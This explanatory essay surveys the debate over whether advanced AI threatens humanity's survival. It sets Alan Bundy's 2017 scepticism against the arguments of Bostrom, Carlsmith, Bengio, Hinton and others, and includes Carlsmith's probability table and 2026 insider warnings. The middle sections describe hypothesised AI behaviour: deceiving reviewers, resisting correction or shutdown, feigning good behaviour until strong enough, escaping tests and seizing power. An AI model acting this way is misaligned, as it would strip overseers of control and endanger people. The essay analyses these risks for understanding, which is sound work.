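# Do AI Researchers Think Advanced AI Threatens Humanity's Survival? Alan Bundy, Other Sceptics and Those Who Warn of Catastrophe

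## What the experts are disagreeing about

Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers think that machines far more capable than people could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future from humanity, and a number of them put the chance above one in ten. Others think that such machines are a remote prospect and that the danger worth worrying about comes from machines too dumb for the work people trust them with. The Edinburgh computer scientist Alan Bundy argued this in *Smart Machines Are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017).

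People who have spent their careers building AI systems disagree about whether advanced AI threatens humanity's survival. They disagree about facts, mostly facts about the future, but some of them only appear to disagree because they interpret the question differently. The terms therefore need defining before the arguments are presented.

### The vocabulary

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. The loss of control is usually called permanent disempowerment. People would go on living, perhaps even comfortably, but machines would decide what happens from then on and nobody could reverse it. When Bundy summarises the fear he rejects, he mentions machines that kill us all and superintelligent machines that keep humans as pets, which would be disempowerment without extinction.

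A disaster that killed a hundred million people but left the rest able to rebuild would be neither, so it would not be existential in this sense, even though it would rank among the worst events in history. The distinction matters in practice because survivors of a recoverable disaster can find out what went wrong and change their ways, which is roughly how engineers made air travel safe. Extinction would leave no one to do this. Waiting for the first serious accident is therefore a tolerable policy for most technologies, but it would be hopeless for a technology if its first serious accident killed everyone.

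Writers on both sides blur the distinction between existential threats and lesser harms. Bundy calls the automation of most human jobs a "potential existential threat", though a society can recover from even severe unemployment. People's estimates for extinction and disempowerment also differ. In 2023 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, estimated a chance of about 20% that AI would take over, and about 50% that humanity would somehow spoil its future irreversibly within ten years of building powerful AI.

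A narrow AI system is skilled at one kind of task and useless at others. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to do any intellectual task a human can. Superintelligence is a machine far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. The distinction between AGI and superintelligence matters because an AGI could be no more formidable than a competent colleague.

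The singularity is the supposed point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and change becomes unpredictable. Bundy traces the term to the mathematician John von Neumann and notes that the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected the event around 2045. Many sceptics direct their criticism at this idea, but someone who finds it confused can still fear AI, because a machine could do irreparable harm without a singularity happening first.

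Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend; a misaligned system pursues something else. Misalignment differs from incompetence because greater skill corrects incompetence but makes misalignment worse. Bundy's example of a dumb machine is a medical program that recommends the wrong treatment because the disease is beyond its range. A misaligned program might diagnose the disease correctly and still recommend the wrong treatment because its training had left it with some other aim.

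Finally, P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The term began as shorthand among people who already knew each other's assumptions. Others can easily misread it, because a figure alone leaves out the outcome, the period and the condition. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI this century, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives. The same beliefs give her a P(doom) of 20% if she means "given AGI", or 10% (0.5 × 0.2) if she means "this century, all things considered" and ignores every other route to disaster.

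### Four claims that people run together

Someone who calls AI an existential threat is usually making four claims at once:

- It is possible to build machines that match or far exceed people at intellectual work.
- Somebody may build them soon.
- They would be dangerous, in the existential sense.
- The danger deserves attention now.

A person can consistently accept some of these and reject others. For example, two engineers at the same company, Maria and Tom, might both expect AGI within ten years. Maria thinks it will do as it is told, because her team has been able to correct every system it has shipped. Tom thinks training will leave it with aims that nobody chose. They agree about what is possible and how soon, but disagree about the danger. Maria may still sign Tom's petition for more safety research, because although she puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and he puts it at 30%,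 she thinks 1% is far too high.

Two professors could agree that AGI is possible, at least fifty years away, and very dangerous in careless hands, yet disagree about whether to start working on the problem now. One wants to leave it to the people who will have the actual machines in front of them, and to spend today's money on fixing faulty medical software. The other wants to start now because he thinks the science and the treaties will take fifty years to get right.

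Maria multiplies the probability of a catastrophe by the number of people it would kill. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people comes to 80 million expected deaths, enough to justify a good deal of research on something that will almost certainly not happen. Many people distrust this reasoning. They object that if a more or less made-up probability can justify funding when the stakes are high enough, the same argument would justify funding work on any imagined catastrophe, provided it was terrible enough. The two sides disagree about how to act on weak evidence, so a better forecast of AI progress would not settle the dispute.

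### From 1965 to 2026

The modern argument is usually dated to I. J. Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good, a statistician, opened with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", rather than with a warning against building one. Later writers, including Connolly, Althaus and Skipper in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, repeat the passage on his idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines able to design better machines would improve at an accelerating rate and leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", and most of the later literature on alignment is about that condition.

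For decades the subject was left largely to science fiction and a few academics. Then in December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", because it would redesign itself ever faster while people, limited by slow biological evolution, could not keep up. The BBC's report, *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, also quoted Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, whose view was milder. He expected full AI within a few decades and thought nobody could know whether it would help people, ignore them or destroy them, but he was betting that it would help.

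A month later, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The Cambridge research centre CSER counted over 70 signers on 11 January in its *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and the total later passed 11,000. The signers recommended research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial", and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Journalists often mistook the letter for a doomsday warning. It doesn't mention extinction or superintelligence, though a longer document attached to it raises the possibility of losing control of superintelligent machines.

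Almost anyone could agree with the 2015 letter in favour of safety research, and people with very different views of the danger signed it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute signed. So did Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI and Grady Booch of IBM, none of whom shared their alarm. LeCun has since put his P(doom) below 0.01%, and Yudkowsky has put his above 95%. The letter is good evidence that the field wanted safety research in 2015, but not of how likely its signers thought a catastrophe was.

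In February 2017 *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the main American society for computer scientists, printed Bundy's article beside another that also doubted the singularity. In a letter titled *Address the Consequences of AI in Advance*, Martin Smith accepted the articles' points but argued that studying the consequences of AGI is not premature, because computer science might be a single conceptual breakthrough away from it and nobody knows when that breakthrough will come. In another letter, Myriam Abramson objected that four famous narrow systems did not represent the whole of AI, and that smart machines threaten humanity in indirect ways. Bundy replied in print that people who extrapolate from success in a narrow area create "real danger to humans, but not to humanity".

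Six years later the alarm came from the top of the profession. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the Statement on AI Risk. It is one sentence long: reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signers:

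- Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists and both winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing
- Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook
- Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the chief executives of three leading AI companies

Meta's leaders did not sign. LeCun was by then Meta's chief AI scientist.

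The organisers deliberately kept the statement short to open up discussion. They explained in a preamble, which DW reported in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. The signers went well beyond the 2015 letter by naming extinction and ranking it with nuclear war. They did not commit themselves to a probability, a date or an account of how it would happen, so someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred could sign in good conscience.

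In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, publicly resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) that two of Anthropic's safety leads who were staying in their jobs backed parts of Coxon's account. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Unlike most people who offer a P(doom), Hubinger specified both the outcome and the period.

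### Who counts as an expert

In 2015 a sceptic could fairly reply that the best-known people warning about AI, Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, did no AI research. That reply no longer held once Hinton and Bengio, who are AI researchers, signed a warning. But it is still unclear whose opinion ought to count, because no profession is devoted to studying extinction by AI.

Machine-learning researchers, who build systems that learn from data, know best how today's systems work and fail, but that knowledge doesn't necessarily give them a view on superintelligence. According to Slate's *The threats that artificial intelligence researchers actually worry about* (2016), the people improving narrow systems are content if a system performs well, however far it is from general intelligence, and the danger they mostly see is lost jobs. Researchers in other branches, such as Bundy's field of automated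 reasoning, have often watched several booms come and go. Bundy cites the hype cycles he has lived through as a reason to expect little from the latest one. Past hype cycles are a sound reason to discount excitement itself, but they are weaker evidence about whether a particular new method will work.

Safety specialists have studied the arguments for catastrophe more closely than anyone, but most of them chose the field because they found those arguments convincing, while researchers who dismissed them went into other work. Testimony from inside the companies has the same problem. Samuel Marks, the other Anthropic lead whom Nolan quotes, wrote of AI developers that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior staff do see models that outsiders cannot. But Marks was giving an impression rather than a count, and Anthropic presumably attracts people who worry, because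 it has long presented itself as the company most concerned with safety.

Forecasters, meaning people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects, are disciplined about probability in a way the other groups often are not. But they earned that record on questions that resolve within months or a few years. Philosophers can test whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but they disagree with one another, as the other groups do. Bostrom made the best-known case for alarm while at Oxford. His Oxford colleague Luciano Floridi wrote in the *Financial Times* that Musk was mistaken to call AI humanity's biggest existential threat (Floridi, 2016).

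A reader who consults only safety specialists will get a much higher estimate of the risk than one who consults researchers on narrow systems, though both groups may be honest. Open letters do not show how common a view is, because they show how many people signed but not how many read the text and declined. The solution is to ask everyone in a defined group the same question and count all the answers. Even then, the wording affects the result. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers that Nolan cites, the typical answer was 5% for extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI.

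## The case that advanced AI could end or disempower humanity

The researchers who fear an AI catastrophe give very different figures, but most of them rely on the same argument. It has five steps:

1. Companies or governments will build very capable AI systems that pursue goals.
2. Training does not reliably give these systems the goals their developers intend.
3. Greater intelligence will not correct a wrong goal.
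4. Almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to gain power and to stop people from changing it or switching it off.
5. A system with enough ability would succeed.

The machine need not be conscious or hate anyone. In the scenarios described by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, AI systems cause harm while pursuing their goals, not out of malice. An intelligence explosion isn't necessary either. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thought very fast progress would make matters worse but saw serious risks without it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out the argument in unusual detail and gives a probability for each step.

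### Machines that pursue goals

An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them to achieve goals. A chess program is an agent only on the chessboard. Carlsmith is concerned with systems that have all of three properties. They outperform the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, business strategy or persuasion, though they may be very bad at many other tasks. They make plans and carry them out. They also understand the world well enough to predict what they could gain from having power over people.

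Companies have a reason to build agents because customers will pay more for a system that does a job than for one that explains how to do it. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate by Stuart Russell that human-level AI would be worth about 10 quadrillion US dollars. They also expect competition to push companies and countries into taking risks that are foolish for humanity as a whole. They compare this to the Cuban Missile Crisis, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war for a strategic advantage.

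They think this first step is the best one to prevent. They propose a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world and give probabilities for answers to questions but would have no goals of its own. People could use it for research, or to check whether an agent's next action is likely to cause harm. They admit that a careless or malicious user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next, carrying out the answer and reporting the result.

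### Training for one goal and getting another

Developers train a modern AI system, either to imitate what people write or to earn a high score on tasks, instead of writing its goals line by line. They keep adjusting it until its behaviour looks right. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this can go wrong.

In goal misspecification, developers train a system for something other than what they want. If a hospital rewards a system for shortening its waiting list, the system may remove patients from the list without treating them. The authors compare the difficulty of specifying a goal to that of drafting a law without loopholes when someone clever stands to gain from finding one. They doubt that anyone can formally state the difference between right and wrong without going through every possible case.

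Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when developers reward exactly the right thing, because the system can learn a different goal that produces the same behaviour during training. Suppose a company trains an assistant to be honest, and its reviewers catch every lie the assistant tells in training. An assistant that has learned to be honest will earn the same score as one that has learned only to avoid lies that reviewers can catch. The difference will appear when the assistant starts talking to customers who can't check what it says. Carlsmith gives a similar example and adds that training may teach the system which lies are detectable.

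Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares put this more strongly in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers grow AI systems rather than design them, and don't understand what they have grown. They compare this process to evolution, which shaped people to pass on their genes. Evolution gave people a taste for sweet food because it helped them do that, but people later invented sweeteners with no nutritional value. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence's goals to diverge from its training in a similar way.

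The comparison with evolution is suggestive but inexact, because developers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead, run millions of tests and change the training when they dislike the results. Carlsmith thought that penalising every visible attempt to gain power might help a lot. He thought perfect alignment was more likely to be very hard than adequate alignment, because a system with imperfect goals might never encounter a situation in which those goals led it to seize power.

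### Why intelligence would not correct the goal

Many people first reply that a machine clever enough to threaten humanity would be clever enough to know what its makers meant. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, partly agrees. In an interview reported in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), he imagined asking an AI to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent AI might conclude that it should get rid of people, whereas a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide to have a better world to live in.

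An AI system can correctly identify what people meant without pursuing it, just as a tax lawyer may understand what Parliament intended and still look for a loophole. Hinton thought greater intelligence might make us safer if the system's main goal were our well-being, but he said that at present its main goal is whatever it has been given.

Bostrom (2012) named the general point the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. He wrote that intelligence and final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". More or less any level of intelligence could therefore in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and an agent could use any amount of that skill to count grains of sand. He allowed a few exceptions, such as a very simple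 system that might lack the memory for a complicated goal, or a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

Some philosophers would object that certain goals are irrational, so a truly intelligent being would give them up. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future suffering in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. Bostrom grants that the man may be irrational, but argues that he could still be a brilliant planner, and that planning ability would make a machine dangerous. He answers moral realists in the same way. There may be moral truths that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, but a machine could be superb at planning and still lack the faculty needed to understand them fully.

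The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. Carlsmith credits the philosopher David Chalmers with the point that intelligence and good goals might still tend to go together in practice. Carlsmith doubts that they would do so simply because some goals are right. If you program a system to lose at chess and then make it more intelligent, it will not start trying to win. But even if he is right, the thesis removes only one reason to expect good goals. The argument that bad goals are likely has to rely on the claim about training.

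### Why almost any goal gives a reason to resist

The next step is Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate aims are useful "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so he expects many intelligent agents to pursue them. He discusses five:

- **Survival.** An agent that still exists next year can do more for its goal than one that doesn't.
- **Keeping its present goals.** If someone changes what the agent is after, it will stop working for what it is after now.
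- **Better thinking.** Better decisions make success more likely.
- **Better technology.** The agent can do more with what it has.
- **Resources.** Energy, matter and computing power are useful for nearly everything.

A modest goal doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Bostrom points out that an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips could never be entirely certain that it had made 32 good ones, so it could check them repeatedly and acquire more resources for further checks. Each check would be less useful than the last, but the agent would carry on as long as checking had no downside and no other action served its goal better.

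Bostrom accepts, however, that an agent may leave resources alone if acquiring them would use up more than they are worth, or if competitors have already secured them. It may even change its own goals to become a more trustworthy partner. His starkest conclusion, that the agent would seek unlimited resources, applies to a superintelligence with no serious opposition. He says nobody fully understands how the presence of equals would change its reasoning.

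The danger to people comes mainly from the first two aims on the list. Developers who discover that a system has a wrong goal will want to correct it or switch the system off, and either would prevent the system from achieving that goal. The system therefore has a reason to resist or, if it is still too weak, to behave well until it is strong enough. Bengio and colleagues compare this to planning a coup. To pretend like this, a system must know that it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use, so *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) counts this knowledge among the preconditions of the argument.

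A sceptic can fairly complain that good behaviour now can't distinguish a safe system from a patient, dangerous one. But the argument does predict that weaker systems should sometimes try to deceive people or escape from test environments before they are skilled enough to get away with it. Carlsmith calls such failures warning shots and thinks they should worry us a great deal. He expects them to become rarer as systems get better at predicting which attempts people will detect, even if nobody has solved the underlying problem. Researchers have since run many experiments to look for such failures.

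In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell proposed dealing with this step by building machines that are uncertain about what people want. Such a machine would have a reason to let people switch it off, because their wish to do so would be evidence that it was about to do something they didn't want.

### Whether such a system would succeed

A system that seeks power may fail to get it. The most familiar argument that a superintelligence would succeed is an analogy Russell calls the gorilla problem: the survival of gorillas now depends on what a more intelligent species decides to do. Carlsmith finds this type of argument suggestive but far from conclusive. He notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet mice have never been at their mercy. Chimpanzees also did not steer human evolution, whereas people can shape the machines they build.

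Bengio and colleagues instead base their argument on the balance of power. Groups of people keep agreements largely because they need each other, or because none could be sure of winning a fight. Bengio and colleagues doubt that this would protect people from machines that can copy themselves and no longer depend on human labour. They compare such machines to an invasive species, because companies are designing them to do exactly what people do now. Even before robots could replace workers, a hostile system might hack infrastructure, influence leaders, or pay people to act for it.

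Carlsmith lists similar routes to power but gives more weight to the obstacles. A system that wants more computing power may need chip factories, which cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide. Laboratories and experiments take time, and the people defending themselves would have AI systems too. But many competing systems could together leave people with no say, even if no single machine conquered the world, much as chimpanzees have no say in what happens to the earth although no one human rules it.

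Hinton thinks people might lose control even to a benevolent machine, which would disempower them even if nobody died. In the interview that Ma reports, he said a very benevolent superintelligence would push people aside only when its task made that essential, but would often take control because "that's the way to get stuff done".

### Near-certain, or just too likely

People who accept all five steps still disagree about how likely the conclusion is. Yudkowsky and Soares think that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods, everyone on earth will die. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has put the probability of catastrophe above 99%. He argues that nobody has shown that people can control a superintelligence, and that control would have to work every time, for ever, against a system that keeps improving.

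Yudkowsky and Soares are not quite fatalists. In *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on their book's website, they call it "defeatist" to give a single P(doom), because the figure depends on what people decide to do. One person may give a high number because she thinks the world cannot prevent a catastrophe, and another because he thinks it can but won't. They fear that listeners who mistake the second view for the first will give up on preventing an avoidable disaster. They also deny that Yudkowsky is 99.999% sure of catastrophe, and say that such confidence would be insane.

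Hinton and Yoshua Bengio hold the moderate version, that the chance is too large to accept. Bengio said in 2023 that he put it at around 20% and had been asking people to talk him out of it: "Please give me arguments, convince me that we shouldn't worry." In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues say it is very hard to work out how likely a catastrophe is. They argue that when the harm could be extreme and the likelihood is unknown, people should establish that an experiment is safe before they run it. A critic could object that this would forbid almost any new technology for which someone can imagine a disaster. The paper's best answer is that it supports each step of its case with an argument, and that a safer way of getting many of the same benefits is available.

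Hinton's estimates of the risk have changed considerably. He gave about 10% in 2023 and said in 2024 that he thought it was above 50%. According to *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he told the BBC in September 2026 that 10% seemed a reasonable guess and 1% would be silly, though nobody knows how to estimate the risk. He also said he used to expect the danger in 30 to 50 years and now thinks it may come within ten.

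By then Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had begun to attack Hinton's figures as unscientific. Hinton answered in an October interview with the *Guardian*. 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) reports that he put the risk at 10% to 20% over the coming decades, and said he wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen, not to make a forecast. He compared it to a car with a 10% chance of rolling over, which nobody would get into. Huang is right that the figure isn't based on measurement, but that doesn't justify a figure near zero, which would also need evidence.

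The two versions lead to different policies. Yudkowsky and Soares think that even a 5% chance of killing everyone would be far more than enough reason to shut down the whole field immediately. Hinton told his interviewer that regulation should work like a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes, and he wants independent evaluators to test models. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he has also joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI. Russell does not fit neatly on either side. He wrote in 2025 that "the AGI race is a race towards the edge of a cliff", which describes where the companies are heading but leaves open whether they will stop.

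The claim that advanced AI will almost certainly end or disempower humanity is also much easier to refute than Hinton's position. One good reason to think alignment might be manageable would be enough to refute it. To refute Hinton, a critic would have to show that the probability of catastrophe is low enough for a sensible person to accept the risk.

### Carlsmith's calculation

Unlike most people who state a P(doom), Carlsmith showed how he got his. In 2021 he estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power in ways nobody intended would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He broke the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

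| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070 it is possible and affordable to build capable, planning, strategically aware systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but are still tempting to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
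| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%. The 20% doubt about incentives comes mainly from the possibility that collections of specialised programs could do most of the work without planning or strategic awareness. The figure for permanent disempowerment is only 40% because a very expensive disaster might not end human control. A trillion dollars is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, and Carlsmith thought governments and companies might well respond effectively after damage on that scale.

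A sceptic might accept every figure in the table except the first, and put the chance that anyone will be able to build such systems by 2070 at only 5%. Her estimate of the overall risk would then be 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 0.4%. That is about a thirteenth of Carlsmith's estimate, though she agrees with him completely about how dangerous the systems would be.

Another sceptic could also arrive at about 0.4% by accepting the 65% but lowering the probability of the third premise from 40% to 3%, because he thinks alignment will be fairly easy. News of rapid progress in AI ought to alarm only the first sceptic, and evidence that trained systems deceive their developers ought to alarm only the second. A survey that recorded only their final figures would count them as holding the same view.

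By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his own estimate to more than 10%. He must have become more pessimistic about some of the later steps, because faster progress in AI could not explain the whole increase. Even with the first premise at 100%, the other figures in the table give 7.9%, and the one or two percentage points he was inclined to add for scenarios outside the table would bring the total to about 10% at most.

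Carlsmith asked readers not to put much weight on his numbers. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the resulting probability ranged from about 1% to 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was thinking about.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid if each one assumes that the earlier premises are true, but people find it hard to estimate them that way. Someone estimating the chance of permanent disempowerment should picture a world where alignment has already proved difficult, companies have released dangerous systems anyway, and the damage has passed a trillion dollars. If she pictures today's world instead, her figure will probably be too low. Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the Multiple Stage Fallacy. People are also reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each added premise lowers the product. Someone 95%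 sure of each of the six premises would get only 74%, and would need to be more than 99% sure of each to get 95%. To counter this bias, Carlsmith rewrote his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%. He again got about 5%, though he admitted that he was by then used to thinking in terms of the original six. A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises were false, for example if someone built a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity when there was no strong incentive to do so.

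Other mistakes would make the estimate too high. Shortening an argument can hide how many things have to go wrong. Carlsmith thought that splitting his argument into many more premises might reveal some of them, but he did not try it. He also felt that the whole scenario was very specific, and that such specific visions of the future are generally wrong. Most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues already worried about it.

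So the calculation cannot tell anyone what the risk is, but it does let two people who disagree find the premise that divides them.

### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge quantities of text. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he said that the safety work at OpenAI and Anthropic was inadequate under the pressure of competition. He did not call it fake, so his accusation was narrower than the headlines suggested. In his account, researchers see the hazards but carry on because they believe a rival will move faster if they stop. He also thought that private companies should not be making this decision alone, and he left the industry altogether.

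Coxon told CNN that he is frightened of AI improving itself, not of what current models can do. He expects self-improvement to lead soon to "superhuman systems that can hack anything", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. His remarks mostly concerned the first and last steps of the argument, that companies will build such systems and that the systems would be strong enough to win.

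Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10% in a reply agreeing with Coxon. This is a much stronger claim than Carlsmith's "more than 10%", which covered the period to 2070 and included disempowerment as well as death. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Hubinger thought Anthropic was making an honest effort but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on course to find one. Because he leads that work, he is a better authority on whether a plan exists than on the probability of extinction.

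More staff joined in over the next two days, and Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected their posts. Anna Wang of Anthropic, formerly of Google DeepMind, said Coxon's view was common among her peers. Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind in June, said that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone, and that his job had been to think about how to stop it. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was unsure what probability to give literal extinction, but he thought humanity would need a lot of luck at the current pace. Paul Christiano, who in 2023 had put the chance of an AI takeover at about 20%, now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

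Later that month Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit, released video testimonies from current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind under the name frominside.ai. The Jerusalem Post ran Reuters' story about them as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high", but gave no time frame. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, said the leading companies were racing each other "kind of blindfolded" and that nobody knew whether the outcome would be a cure for cancer, the loss of every job or everyone's death. The speakers insisted that their fears were sincere and not marketing.

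The testimonies show that the worry extends well beyond Anthropic, but not how many employees share it, because Palisade recorded people who wanted to speak. Neither Hubinger nor Nanda published a calculation that an outsider could check premise by premise. VandeHei and Allen thought it would be reckless to ignore people who see models before the public does, but called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise".

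The insiders disagree about whether the companies could stop. Coxon described researchers who carry on because they expect a competitor to overtake them. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and took part in the Palisade project, told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how much this is purely a coordination problem. He said that people doing something very dangerous should just slow down.

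## Alan Bundy's case that the danger is machines that are too dumb

In 2017, Alan Bundy objected to the first step of the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe. He doubted that anyone would soon build a machine capable enough for its goals to matter. He also thought that people who worried about such machines were overlooking the damage that much stupider ones could do.

Bundy came to Edinburgh in 1971 with a doctorate in mathematical logic and has spent his career on automated reasoning, which aims to get computers to draw conclusions and prove theorems. The main obstacle is that there are far too many possible proofs to search. If a program can make ten different moves at each step, there are 10²⁰ sequences of twenty moves, and a computer a thousand times faster gets only three moves further in the same time. Bundy's best-known remedy is proof planning, in which a program first outlines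 a proof using patterns that succeed in similar cases, then fills in the details. According to the Royal Society, companies use his work to speed up formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a computer program does what it should.

Bundy did not like telling people what computers would never do. In Archives of IT's *Alan Bundy Full Interview Transcript* (2020), he recalled a talk by the mathematician Roger Penrose, who described a proof about hexagons and thought no machine could manage it because it depended on seeing them in three dimensions. Bundy took this as a challenge and started a project on programs that reason directly with diagrams, though he said Penrose remained unconvinced.

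### Why he did not expect general intelligence soon

Bundy thought Ray Kurzweil had arrived at 2045 as the date of the singularity by extrapolating Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. On this view, machines would rival people in speed and memory by 2045. In *Smart Machines Are Not a Threat to Humanity*, Bundy answered that AI also needs new algorithms and new concepts to base them on, which faster chips don't provide.

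Bundy was right, because even a fast computer can get lost searching for a proof. But his point only removes Kurzweil's reason for expecting a singularity in 2045. It gives no reason to expect a later date, because nobody knows when someone will have the next important idea.

Bundy's own research also complicates the point. He told Archives of IT that he was working on programs that repair faulty representations of the world, for instance by changing a theory of physics when its predictions don't match what experimenters observe. If such programs became good enough, they would produce some of the new concepts that progress in AI depends on. That is close to the intelligence explosion I. J. Good described.

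Bundy's deeper objection to the singularity was that it presupposed a ladder of intelligence, something like IQ, with every animal species on its own rung and AI climbing past them one by one. He agreed with the philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman that intelligence is more like a space with many dimensions, in which AI moves in many directions at once. AI systems end up in parts of that space where no animal has ever been, because they are brilliant at one thing and hopeless at everything else.

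He gave four examples:

- **Deep Blue**, IBM's chess computer, beat Garry Kasparov but could not even move the pieces on a physical board.
- **Tartan Racing**, a driverless car from Carnegie Mellon University and General Motors, won a 2007 contest in urban driving run by DARPA, an American military research agency. It could only drive.
- **Watson**, also from IBM, beat the champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. IBM was adapting it for healthcare and other industries, but Bundy expected each version to be just as narrow.
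- **AlphaGo**, from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one. It too needed a person to move its pieces.

The printed article misdates two of the matches, though neither error affects Bundy's argument. It puts Deep Blue's victory in 1996, but Kasparov won that year's match and lost the rematch in May 1997. It puts AlphaGo's victory over Lee in October 2015, but AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, that month and played Lee in March 2016. Bundy's manuscript of *Smart Machines Are Not a Threat to Humanity*, dated June 2016, has the right date for AlphaGo but the same mistake about Deep Blue.

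Bundy argued that engineers could not create a general system just by connecting hundreds of narrow ones to a "Big Switch" that sends each task to the right specialist. People routinely combine several mental processes in a single task, which a switch does not do. For example, a doctor giving bad news to a frightened patient has to understand the disease, read the patient's face and choose her words all at once. Passing the case from a diagnosis program to a conversation program would not do the same job, because what the doctor says next depends on what she sees while she is speaking.

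Most researchers agreed that a general system would need common sense, such as the knowledge that turning over a full glass will spill it. Bundy cited a 2015 review by Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who found progress on reasoning about time, shapes and other agents but thought many intractable problems remained. People had been trying to build general intelligence since the Dartmouth conference launched the field in 1956, and Bundy saw no reason to think progress would now speed up.

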